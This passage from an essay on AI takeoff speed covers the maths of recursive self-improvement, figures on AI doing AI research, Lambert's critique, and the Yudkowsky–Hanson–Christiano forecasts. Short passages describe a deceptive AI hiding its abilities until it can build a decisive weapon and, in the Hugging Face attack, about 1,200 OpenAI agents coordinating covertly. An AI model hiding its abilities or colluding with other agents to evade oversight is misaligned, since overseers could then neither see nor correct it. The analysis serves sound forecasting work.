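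Ord proves that ability can reach infinity by a finite date only under two conditions. Generation times must shrink towards zero fast enough for infinitely many generations to fit into a finite period, and their gains must add up to infinity.

Suppose each generation takes six months and is a thousand times as able as the last. After ten years, or 20 generations, ability is 10⁶⁰ times its starting level, which is enormous but finite. Ability is finite at every other date too, however large the steps, because only a finite number of finite steps can come before any given date.

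Now suppose the generations take 6 months, 3 months, 1.5 months and so on:

6 + 3 + 1.5 + 0.75 + … = 12

Infinitely many generations fit within 12 months, so even if each adds only one unit of ability, the total passes every finite level within the year. The computer scientist Ray Solomonoff described a similar case in 1985, in which AIs design faster computers and then run on them. If the first doubling of speed takes two years, the second takes one year and the third takes six months, and so on, so speed becomes infinite after four years.

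Even if each generation takes less time than the last, an infinite number of generations can still take forever. This happens if the nth generation takes 6/n months (6, 3, 2, 1.5, 1.2 and so on), although the first million generations would take only about seven years.

Physical limits keep the halving series from continuing forever. Computing and testing take time, and new chips have to be manufactured. Once generations can't get any shorter, only a finite number fit into any period. The table compares four cases, each starting with a six-month generation.

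| Generation time | Generations finished in 12 months | In 24 months | Ability after 24 months if each generation adds 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always six months | 2 | 4 | 1.08 times the start |
| Halves until it reaches one month | 4 | 16 | 1.37 times |
| Halves until it reaches one day | 9 | 374 | About 1,650 times |
| Halves without limit | Infinitely many | No longer meaningful | Infinite |

Ord thinks a lower limit of this kind is very likely. Some loops are extremely short, such as an AI rewriting the software that feeds it its tasks, but he expects their gains to run out quickly if the model itself stays the same. Better text-prediction training takes months, and a new generation of chip-making machines can take decades. He finds it plausible that growth would accelerate while generations were getting shorter, continue at a fast but steady exponential rate once they stopped getting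 shorter, and level off as ability approached some ceiling.

Foom is still possible under this result, which rules out only infinite growth. With one-day generations, the table shows ability rising about 1,650-fold within two years, with nearly all of the increase in the second year. Ord warns that AI could be dangerous even if it only made progress ten times as fast, which would fit a decade of human-only research into every year.

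Generation time, the delay before an improvement produces a better research AI, also limits how much money can help. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, uses a reproduction number that works like the k in Fermi's reactor. If that number is 1.5 and the generation time is six months, the extra gains can't double faster than about every ten months, no matter how many people and chips a company adds. With a generation time of one month, the minimum doubling time falls to about seven weeks.

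### How much AI research AI does now

According to Chan and colleagues, Anthropic has reported that the share of its research and development that Claude completes with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. Anthropic says Claude "leads" this work. The company made the measurement itself and used its own models to rate the work.

Claude's share of the work is different from the speedup it produces. If Claude did that 26% without taking any human time and everything else took as long as before, the same staff would get through about 1.35 times as much. The growth from 1% in five months is more impressive than the 26% itself, though staff probably started with the work that was easiest to hand over.

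After its staff reported the fourfold gain in productivity, Anthropic said that doubling its overall pace of progress would take a gain roughly ten times larger than the one it observed. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* replies that a much smaller gain would be enough, about a fivefold acceleration of the staff's work.

This disagreement affects how much a fourfold productivity gain would speed up progress. Suppose the pace of progress rises as a fixed power of productivity. If doubling the pace takes a fortyfold gain, a fourfold gain makes progress 1.3 times as fast. If it takes only a fivefold gain, a fourfold gain makes progress 1.8 times as fast. Redwood's critic doubts that staff are four times as productive, so the true effect could be lower than either figure.

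OpenAI said in *Research acceleration* (6 September 2026) that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Its next target is an automated AI researcher by March 2028, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*.

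OpenAI also counted 3.1 workdays of agent activity for every human workday. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* warns that this does not mean agents have replaced three researchers, because the figure measures how much work staff hand over, and people still decide what needs doing. Help Net Security reports that more than half of the four- to eight-hour tasks that the agents completed successfully needed human intervention. Kahn's *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (2026) reports that, in an essay published at the same time, Pachocki called on AI companies to slow down voluntarily.

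Tests of particular skills have had mixed results. When Anthropic compared Claude Mythos Preview with human researchers at choosing the next step in a project, the model made the better choice 64% of the time, up from 50% for Anthropic's 2025 models. But OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra still fails some research debugging tasks that experienced people can finish in hours or days.

Nearly all of these numbers come from companies with a stake in the results, and each company counts something different. *When AI Builds AI*, a report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, says the evidence depends almost entirely on "patchy, voluntary releases of information". It also warns that extreme scenarios may be hard to detect or rule out in advance.

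### Whether progress is speeding up

If the loop were already strong, AI should be improving faster. Epoch AI measures this from outside the companies with its capabilities index, which combines 37 benchmarks. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* reports that Epoch sees a faster trend from early 2024. That was before AI agents did much research, so the loop is an unlikely cause. Todd thinks AI has made researchers noticeably more productive, but probably not enough to cause a large acceleration.

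Claude Mythos Preview briefly looked like the start of another acceleration. Using Anthropic's own scores, Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* found that the company had apparently made at least half a year's normal progress in two months. It noted, however, that the model may simply have been much larger than earlier ones, which would make the jump a one-off, and that Anthropic may do better on its own tests than on Epoch's. Epoch's later data support these doubts. From September 2024 to 1 September 2026, the best score rose by about 14 points a year, close to the 15 points a year that Epoch had found before Mythos Preview existed.

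Spending on chips also drives the index, so a steady index doesn't show that the loop is weak. Computing power for training has grown four- to fivefold a year. At 6.5 points for every 2.7-fold increase, that would add 9 to 10 points a year, while a yearly tripling of efficiency would add about 7. The sum is slightly above what Epoch observes. More than half of the expected rise therefore comes from larger training runs, and AI's help with algorithms could grow a good deal before it showed in the total. Burtsev argues more generally that progress can be fast without a self-amplifying loop, and that such a loop can begin before progress looks any faster.

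METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model can complete half the time, seems to show more acceleration. It doubled about every seven months at first and has doubled every three or four months since 2024. But Ord doubts that it is a good guide to an intelligence explosion. A model with a 1% chance of going wrong in each hour of work has a 50% chance of failing within about 69 hours. If the hourly chance falls to 0.1%, the horizon grows to about 690 hours. As the chance of error approaches zero, the horizon approaches infinity, even if the model has only become more reliable at one kind of task.

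Measurements like these can't show whether an explosion has started, because infinite growth depends on the whole curve. In Ord's example, ability grows by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the one after. If that pattern continued, ability would still be finite on every date, even though the growth looks explosive.

### Lambert's lossy self-improvement

The AI researcher Nathan Lambert accepts that AI is improving AI but doesn't expect a fast takeoff. His March 2026 Interconnects essay, *Lossy self-improvement*, compares the loop to a process that loses something in each cycle. He expects large, socially disruptive changes within a few years, but thinks progress will look more linear than exponential after that.

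His main reason is that AI can take over too narrow a part of the research. An agent can run experiments all night to lower a model's error on a test, but a lower error doesn't always make a model more useful to people. The best researchers get many ideas to work together in one system. In post-training, he says, over 90% of the difficulty is in gaining the last 1 to 3% of performance without making the model worse at something else. He also remembers the excitement during his doctorate about software that would design neural networks automatically, but such software never changed his job.

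He also expects little from adding more agents. A researcher with three or four gets far more done, and some people can use 30 or 40, but hardly anyone could think of 300 useful tasks every day. Copies of one model also tend to try the same things. Amdahl's law, a rule from computer design, gives the maximum speedup. If 60% of a project can be split among any number of agents and 40% can't, even infinitely many agents would make it only two and a half times as fast.

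His third reason is that people control the money. Companies may let agents use up to a million dollars' worth of computing a day on small improvements, but he doubts they would give agents billions of dollars' worth to run experiments from start to finish.

The point about narrow research fits the evidence best, since AI still seems strongest where results are easy to check. The argument about agents is weaker, because it partly depends on a person handing out the tasks. Lambert thinks AI managers would soon hit the same limit. But in the July attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to work separately set up a message board and used it to coordinate. Hacking a company is different from doing research, but the attack suggests that large groups of agents can organise themselves. The argument about money describes a choice companies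 could change, especially if a rival went first.

Lambert's forecast of linear progress is hard to test because the shape of the curve depends on the scale. Ord illustrates this with chess programs, whose ratings on the standard Elo scale have risen at a roughly steady rate. A fixed gain in Elo points multiplies a player's odds of winning by a fixed amount, so the same progress is exponential when measured in odds. Similarly, a gain of fourteen points a year on Epoch's index is linear, but Cunningham and colleagues treat each point as multiplying ability by 2.7, which makes the growth in ability exponential. Lambert could therefore be right about the index even if Yudkowsky is right about what machines can do as their scores rise.

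### The distance to foom

The evidence suggests that AI is moderately speeding up AI research now, and a much larger speedup is plausible within a few years. In August 2025, METR asked forecasters how likely the combined growth rate of computing power and algorithmic efficiency was to triple by 2029. Experts gave it a 20% chance, and people with strong forecasting records gave it 8%. They answered before the 2026 models came out and might well give higher numbers today.

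Chan and colleagues calculate that, even with full automation and no bottlenecks, progress would take 17 months to become ten times as fast. Most people would call that a fast takeoff, but in foom the whole leap would take only days to months.

Current generation times would make it very hard to multiply algorithmic efficiency a thousandfold in half a year. If a generation takes three months, only two fit into that time, and each would have to improve efficiency about 32-fold. At the present rate of tripling every year, efficiency improves about 1.3-fold in three months. Shorter generations would make the task easier, and developers can already improve a finished model through more post-training. Nobody knows how far that can go before they need a new base model.

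Byrnes's version of a sudden takeoff doesn't depend on this arithmetic, because it needs little or no self-improvement. The figures from Anthropic, OpenAI and Epoch all concern language models, so they provide almost no evidence about whether he is right.

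## What each view predicts about takeoff speed, and how the predictions have fared

Yudkowsky, Byrnes and Hanson disagree about how long a takeoff will last and what people will see before it. The AI researcher Paul Christiano holds a view between Yudkowsky's and Hanson's.

| | How long takeoff lasts | How local it is | What people see beforehand | How human-like the first very powerful systems are |
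|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Yudkowsky** | Weeks or hours (2008); less definite later | One project pulls far ahead of the world | Perhaps ordinary economic growth until the end | Strange inner workings and values |
| **Byrnes** | Up to two years | One small team at first | Very little, because language models do better until late | Brain-like inner workings; ruthless unless somebody designs kinder drives |
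| **Christiano** | A few years | Many companies and countries | A world economy growing several times faster than now | No particular forecast |
| **Hanson** | Five to ten years | The whole world economy | AIs doing a growing share of jobs | Roughly human behaviour and social role, with some human values |

These durations have different starting points. Byrnes starts counting while his new method is still well below human ability, and Hanson starts when economic growth first picks up. Yudkowsky's range runs from a few hours to a few years, depending on the starting point.

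### Christiano's four-year doubling

Christiano predicts that world output will double over some complete four-year period before it first doubles in a single year, as *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* reports. He also expects an eight-year doubling before a two-year one. An economy that doubles in four years grows by 19% a year, so people would have several extraordinary years to notice that something was happening. Christiano still puts the chance of a fast takeoff at about one in three.

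He calls this a slow takeoff, but it is slow only compared with Yudkowsky's. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose categories AI Impacts lists, defines a slow takeoff as lasting decades or centuries and a moderate one as lasting months or years.

Christiano expects a gradual takeoff mainly because whenever someone can build an impressive machine, someone could probably have built a slightly worse but still useful one a little earlier. He applies this to self-improvement too, arguing that some AI will be mediocre at AI research before any AI is great at it. The human work needed for each breakthrough would shrink gradually, perhaps to a few seconds, so removing the last of it would make little difference.

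Yudkowsky answers that the mediocre stage might last a month, or an hour, because a tiny change can push a feedback loop past its threshold, as in Fermi's reactor. He also cites the gap in ability between chimpanzees and humans. Christiano replies that evolution wasn't selecting chimpanzees for science or technology, so a small change could greatly improve those abilities. AI companies are always looking for useful abilities, so he expects them to leave fewer such gains undiscovered.

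An AI's ability could also rise smoothly while its effects come suddenly. Scott Alexander imagines an AI whose IQ triples every year. Someone publishes a minor paper the year it goes from 5 to 15, but society changes completely the year it goes from 66 to 200.

Yudkowsky gives two further reasons why economic output might not signal a coming takeoff. Regulators can keep useful products off the market, as they have with self-driving cars. A deceptive AI might also hide its abilities. If its IQ is 200 and doubles every six months, it will reach 800 in a year. If it needs an IQ of 800 to build a decisive weapon, its best plan may be to look harmless until then.

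Christiano's test therefore measures how widely people use AI as well as how fast it improves. If AI takes two years to go from being able to transform the economy to being superintelligent, there may be no time for a four-year doubling, even if progress is perfectly smooth.

*A slow takeoff might still look fast* works out roughly where the boundary between slow and fast takeoff lies. If AIs can replace humans at everything, world output is human output plus AI output. If human output is 1 and AI output triples every year, the total first doubles within a year when AI output goes from 1 to 3, taking the total from 2 to 4. Four years before that year began, AI output was only 1/81, so the total was about 1.01. The total nearly doubled over those four years, and ordinary growth in human output completes the doubling. If AI output grew fivefold a year instead, the total would have risen by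 only about a third before its first one-year doubling, plus any growth in human output, so the takeoff would count as fast.

Hanson's forecast can fall on either side of this boundary. In 2024 he said the acceleration would take perhaps five years, and according to Shapira, he expects the economy to end up doubling every two months. If the growth rate rises by the same proportion each year from today's level, world output grows only about 1.6-fold in the four years before its first one-year doubling, which is a fast takeoff by Christiano's definition. In 2023, in Overcoming Bias' *AI Risk Again*, Hanson allowed roughly a decade. Under the same assumption, if the economy ended up doubling every three months, output would triple in those four years, and the takeoff would be slow.

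Christiano and Hanson differ little about speed and more in how sure they are. Christiano thinks a fast takeoff is a serious possibility, while Hanson is nearly certain that no single project will leave everyone else behind. Hanson also bases his forecast on the history of economic growth, while Christiano bases his mostly on how people develop technology.

### Hanson's indicator

In 2024, Hanson thought human-level AI might be a century away, based on tracking the share of jobs that AIs can do more cheaply than people. Jobs are a demanding measure because a system has to do everything an employer needs, not only the parts that fit in a test. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026) gives him some support. It calls using complex benchmarks to predict automation fundamentally flawed, and its example is OpenAI's GDPval, a set of realistic work tasks that took hundreds of experts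 and probably millions of dollars to build.

He also distrusts the dates that AI researchers give. According to a summary of his interview with AI Impacts, he thinks people are overconfident about distant, abstract events, and they give different dates if asked instead when most people will lose their jobs. If progress comes in small steps and nobody knows how many remain, he sees no good reason to think we are five years away rather than only halfway there.

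However, an estimate based on jobs depends heavily on the growth rate. If AIs' share of all work started at 1%, it would take a century to reach half at 4% growth a year, but less than ten years at 50%. A long period of slow automation is weak evidence for the 4% rate once a new kind of AI has started to spread.

Hanson expects to see any change of pace as it happens, because it would take years and "wouldn't happen on one weekend". Shapira objects that jobs data would come too late as a warning, and compares us to tigers who noticed humans only once the Industrial Revolution had built factories. (Humans drove the Tasmanian tiger to extinction by 1936.) He thinks the tigers needed to react when the first humans sat around campfires, and that the equivalent moment for us was deep learning in the 2010s. He also mentions Covid, which people could in theory have stopped early by all staying at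 home, but it spread too far before they acted.

Jobs data would give good warning of the kind of takeoff Hanson predicts, but little or none of the kinds he thinks unlikely. Suppose governments take notice when AIs do 5% of all work. The share must then double 3.3 times to reach half. If each doubling takes 18 months, governments have five years, much as Hanson expects. If each takes two months, they have less than seven months. And if one company keeps its best system for its own research, as Byrnes expects a small team to do, the takeoff may not appear in jobs data at all.

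### Who did better in the 2008 debate

A 2023 post on the forum LessWrong, *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, searched the debate volume for claims that later events could test. For each claim, the post's author asked whether Yudkowsky's or Hanson's readers would have been more surprised by what happened. Five of the claims were fairly easy to judge.

| Claim | Yudkowsky | Hanson | Who did better |
|---|---|---|---|
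| Cyc, a huge hand-built database of facts, is a promising route to AI | No | Yes | Yudkowsky |
| Brain emulations will come before other human-level AI | Probably not | Slightly more likely than not | Yudkowsky, by a little |
| AIs will be able to share what they have learned | Only with difficulty | Yes | Hanson |
| Improvements to one AI will help other projects | Rarely | Yes | Hanson |
| Progress will depend heavily on computing power | No | Yes | Hanson |

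The author concluded that Hanson had done a little better, but said other readers might call it a tie or a clear win for Hanson. Readers objected to several of the verdicts.

Yudkowsky guessed that a mind about as smart as a human could run on a desktop computer from 2008, or maybe 1996. But the deep learning boom began in 2012 with AlexNet, an image-recognition network that used mostly existing ideas on much faster chips. By the author's figures, the computing power used in a training run rose more than 10,000-fold between 2012 and 2020, while better algorithms cut the computing needed to match AlexNet 44-fold. Anyone who relied on Yudkowsky's account would have been badly surprised by how much money and hardware this progress took. One reader replied that researchers in 2008 would have got further with today's algorithms than with today's chips alone. That reader may be right, and Byrnes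 still expects human-level AI to fit on a gaming card.

The verdict on sharing is less certain. Companies can't directly transfer what one language model has learned into another that was trained separately. Averaging the two models' weights works only if the models share their early training, and companies mostly train new models from scratch. Training one model on another's answers does work, and by 2023 hobbyists were doing it to copy some of GPT-4's behaviour into versions of Meta's LLaMA. This supports Hanson's expectation that abilities will spread, but the method requires access to the leader's answers, so a project that stopped selling access would be much harder to copy.

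The table also leaves out the dispute over general methods and human knowledge, which the author found too unclear to score. Yudkowsky claimed support from AlphaGo Zero, AlphaZero's 2017 forerunner, because it mastered Go without any human games. But Go has fixed rules. GPT-4, a far more general system, needed an enormous amount of human writing, which fits Hanson's emphasis on content. However, Hanson had admired Cyc because its makers added knowledge piece by piece, and a reader argued that on this view language models shouldn't have worked. Yudkowsky later claimed he had predicted that simple designs would generalise widely, but the author searched the volume and found no clear statement of this, only a prediction that a few big insights, perhaps ten or perhaps just one or two, would be enough.

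Another reader gave Yudkowsky a clear advantage on short timelines and general designs, and Hanson one on computing power, heavy investment and large projects that sell their output to the world. That seems fairer than a score of three to two. The points in Hanson's favour bear on whether a takeoff would be local, and those in Yudkowsky's on how soon it might come. Neither set is evidence about what happens once AI does most AI research.

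### What has happened since

The success of AI agents in late 2025 fit neither Hanson's view nor Yudkowsky's well. In *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, Wiblin (2026) recalls that the programmer Andrej Karpathy called agents "slop" in October and said they would need another decade of work, but in December was comparing them to alien tools. As far as Wiblin can tell, nobody had found a deep new insight in the meantime. Companies had trained larger models for longer, with more reinforcement learning. Hanson didn't expect such a simple method to achieve so much, and Yudkowsky thought progress would come from insight rather than scale.

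Hanson can point out that the recipe worked best on programming, the skill companies had prioritized, while Yudkowsky can point to how sudden the change felt. A small, steady improvement can turn an unreliable agent into a useful one within a few months, as in Alexander's IQ example. If a job has 100 steps and any mistake ruins it, an agent that gets each step right 98% of the time finishes the job 13% of the time. At 99.5%, it finishes 61% of the time.

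Progress since then makes Hanson's estimate of a century look doubtful but doesn't refute it. By July 2026 the best models could often complete programming tasks that take a person 12 to 24 hours. But these tasks have clear instructions, and the people METR compares the models with have never seen the code before. Someone who knew it well might need only a tenth of the time. METR also uses a rule of thumb that a model with a 50% overall success rate always completes about a third of the tasks, sometimes completes another third, and never completes the rest. Hanson's measure depends on messier work, and AIs still struggle in experiments where they run a simulated vending machine or manage the staff and suppliers of a real café.

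AI's effect on the wider economy is still hard to see. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 459*, describes a paper that puts the American AI economy at about $250 billion in 2025. That is under 1% of American output, so even if it doubled in a year it would add less than a percentage point to growth. The paper also estimates that the sector is growing by 2,600% a year in real terms, after a quality adjustment that counts a better answer as more output even if its price has fallen. The economist Erik Brynjolfsson estimated that American productivity grew by 2.7% in 2025, nearly twice its recent average, but nobody has shown how much of that came from AI.

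In the six months before July 2026, the combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic grew at a rate that would multiply it eightfold in a year. If all AI output grew at that rate until it rivalled human output, it would be well past the threefold boundary in Christiano's test, and takeoff would count as fast. But growth this fast rarely lasts. Wiblin notes that if Anthropic's revenue kept growing as it did over the same period, it would pass the present output of the world in early 2028. Companies can also double their spending on AI for a while without producing nearly twice as much.

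Most forecasters expect far less growth than Christiano or Hanson describes. Asia Times reports on a Forecasting Research Institute survey in which every group thought striking progress in AI was likely within a few years. Only the AI experts predicted a major acceleration in economic growth, to 4% or 5% a year. At 5%, an economy takes about 14 years to double. If they are right, very capable AI could arrive while Christiano's four-year doubling and Hanson's new growth mode are both still far off.

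### Whether one developer is pulling away

AI development looks more like Hanson's competing firms than Yudkowsky's single project. There are few leading developers, but none is far ahead of the others. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 started the rush to agents in late 2025, and in 2026 an OpenAI model disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry. Anthropic's revenue has grown much faster than the two companies' combined revenue, so the balance between them can shift a great deal in half a year.

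The high cost of computing makes it hard for small newcomers to compete. It is just as hard for a leading company to multiply its computing power tenfold in a month, unless its AI can steal more or learn to need much less. According to Wiblin, the world's supply of AI computing power triples every year, but the number of machines that print advanced chips rises by only 20%. By July 2026, renting an H100, a chip from 2022, cost 50% more than it had in December.

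But a close race today is poor evidence that the race would stay close during a takeoff. Yudkowsky's argument about speed implies that a four-month lag, which matters little now, would leave a rival hundreds of times less capable if ability began to double every two weeks. Public comparisons also cover mainly released models, so they can miss a much better one that a company keeps to itself. They can also miss a small team with Byrnes's new learning method, because its system would probably score badly until shortly before it overtook all the others.

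### Observations that would separate the views

Yudkowsky and Christiano had great difficulty finding predictions on which they disagreed. Both expect steady growth, but Yudkowsky expects it to end with everyone suddenly dying, so their forecasts look the same for most of the time. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* reports that after three months they settled on a bet about the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. Yudkowsky thought AI was a little more likely to win it by the middle of the decade than Christiano did. Experimental systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal scores in July 2025. This is only weak evidence for Yudkowsky's view, because the bet was about the speed of progress in mathematics and was only loosely connected to takeoff.

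Rapid growth in world output would be much better evidence. Suppose someone starts with Christiano's one-in-three chance of a fast takeoff and thinks two years of 10% growth are four times as likely before a slow takeoff as before a fast one. Seeing that growth should lower their estimate to one in nine. Ordinary growth is weaker evidence, because Yudkowsky expects it until takeoff and Christiano expects it until powerful AI is in wide use.

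Another test is whether AIs learn messy jobs one at a time or all together. Hanson expects AIs to have many partly separate skills, so one that learns to run a café should still need a lot of new training to manage a building site. Shapira expects them to have one general ability to find plans that work. If a single model quickly became competent at dozens of unrelated jobs without special training for any of them, that would seriously weaken Hanson's account of intelligence and his argument that no single improvement can be very large.

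The warning sign of a local takeoff would be the leader's gap over its rivals widening in ability rather than in months, especially if the leader used its best systems to improve their successors and stopped selling access to them. It would support Hanson's and Christiano's views if rivals kept matching each advance within a few months even as progress sped up. Outsiders could check this only if companies let them test unreleased models.

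Testing Byrnes's view requires a different kind of evidence. A commenter on Astral Codex Ten argues that AI still needs continual learning, the ability to keep absorbing new knowledge as it works, and that neither imitation nor reinforcement learning with automatic checks can replace it. Byrnes has said he believes nobody can turn the current training of language models into real continual learning. If somebody did, and the resulting model spent months inventing concepts and building on them, his case for a separate new paradigm would be much weaker. If a small group instead got similar results from a different algorithm, using a thousandth of the usual computing power, his forecast of a sudden leap would be much more credible, even if every language model benchmark stayed on trend.
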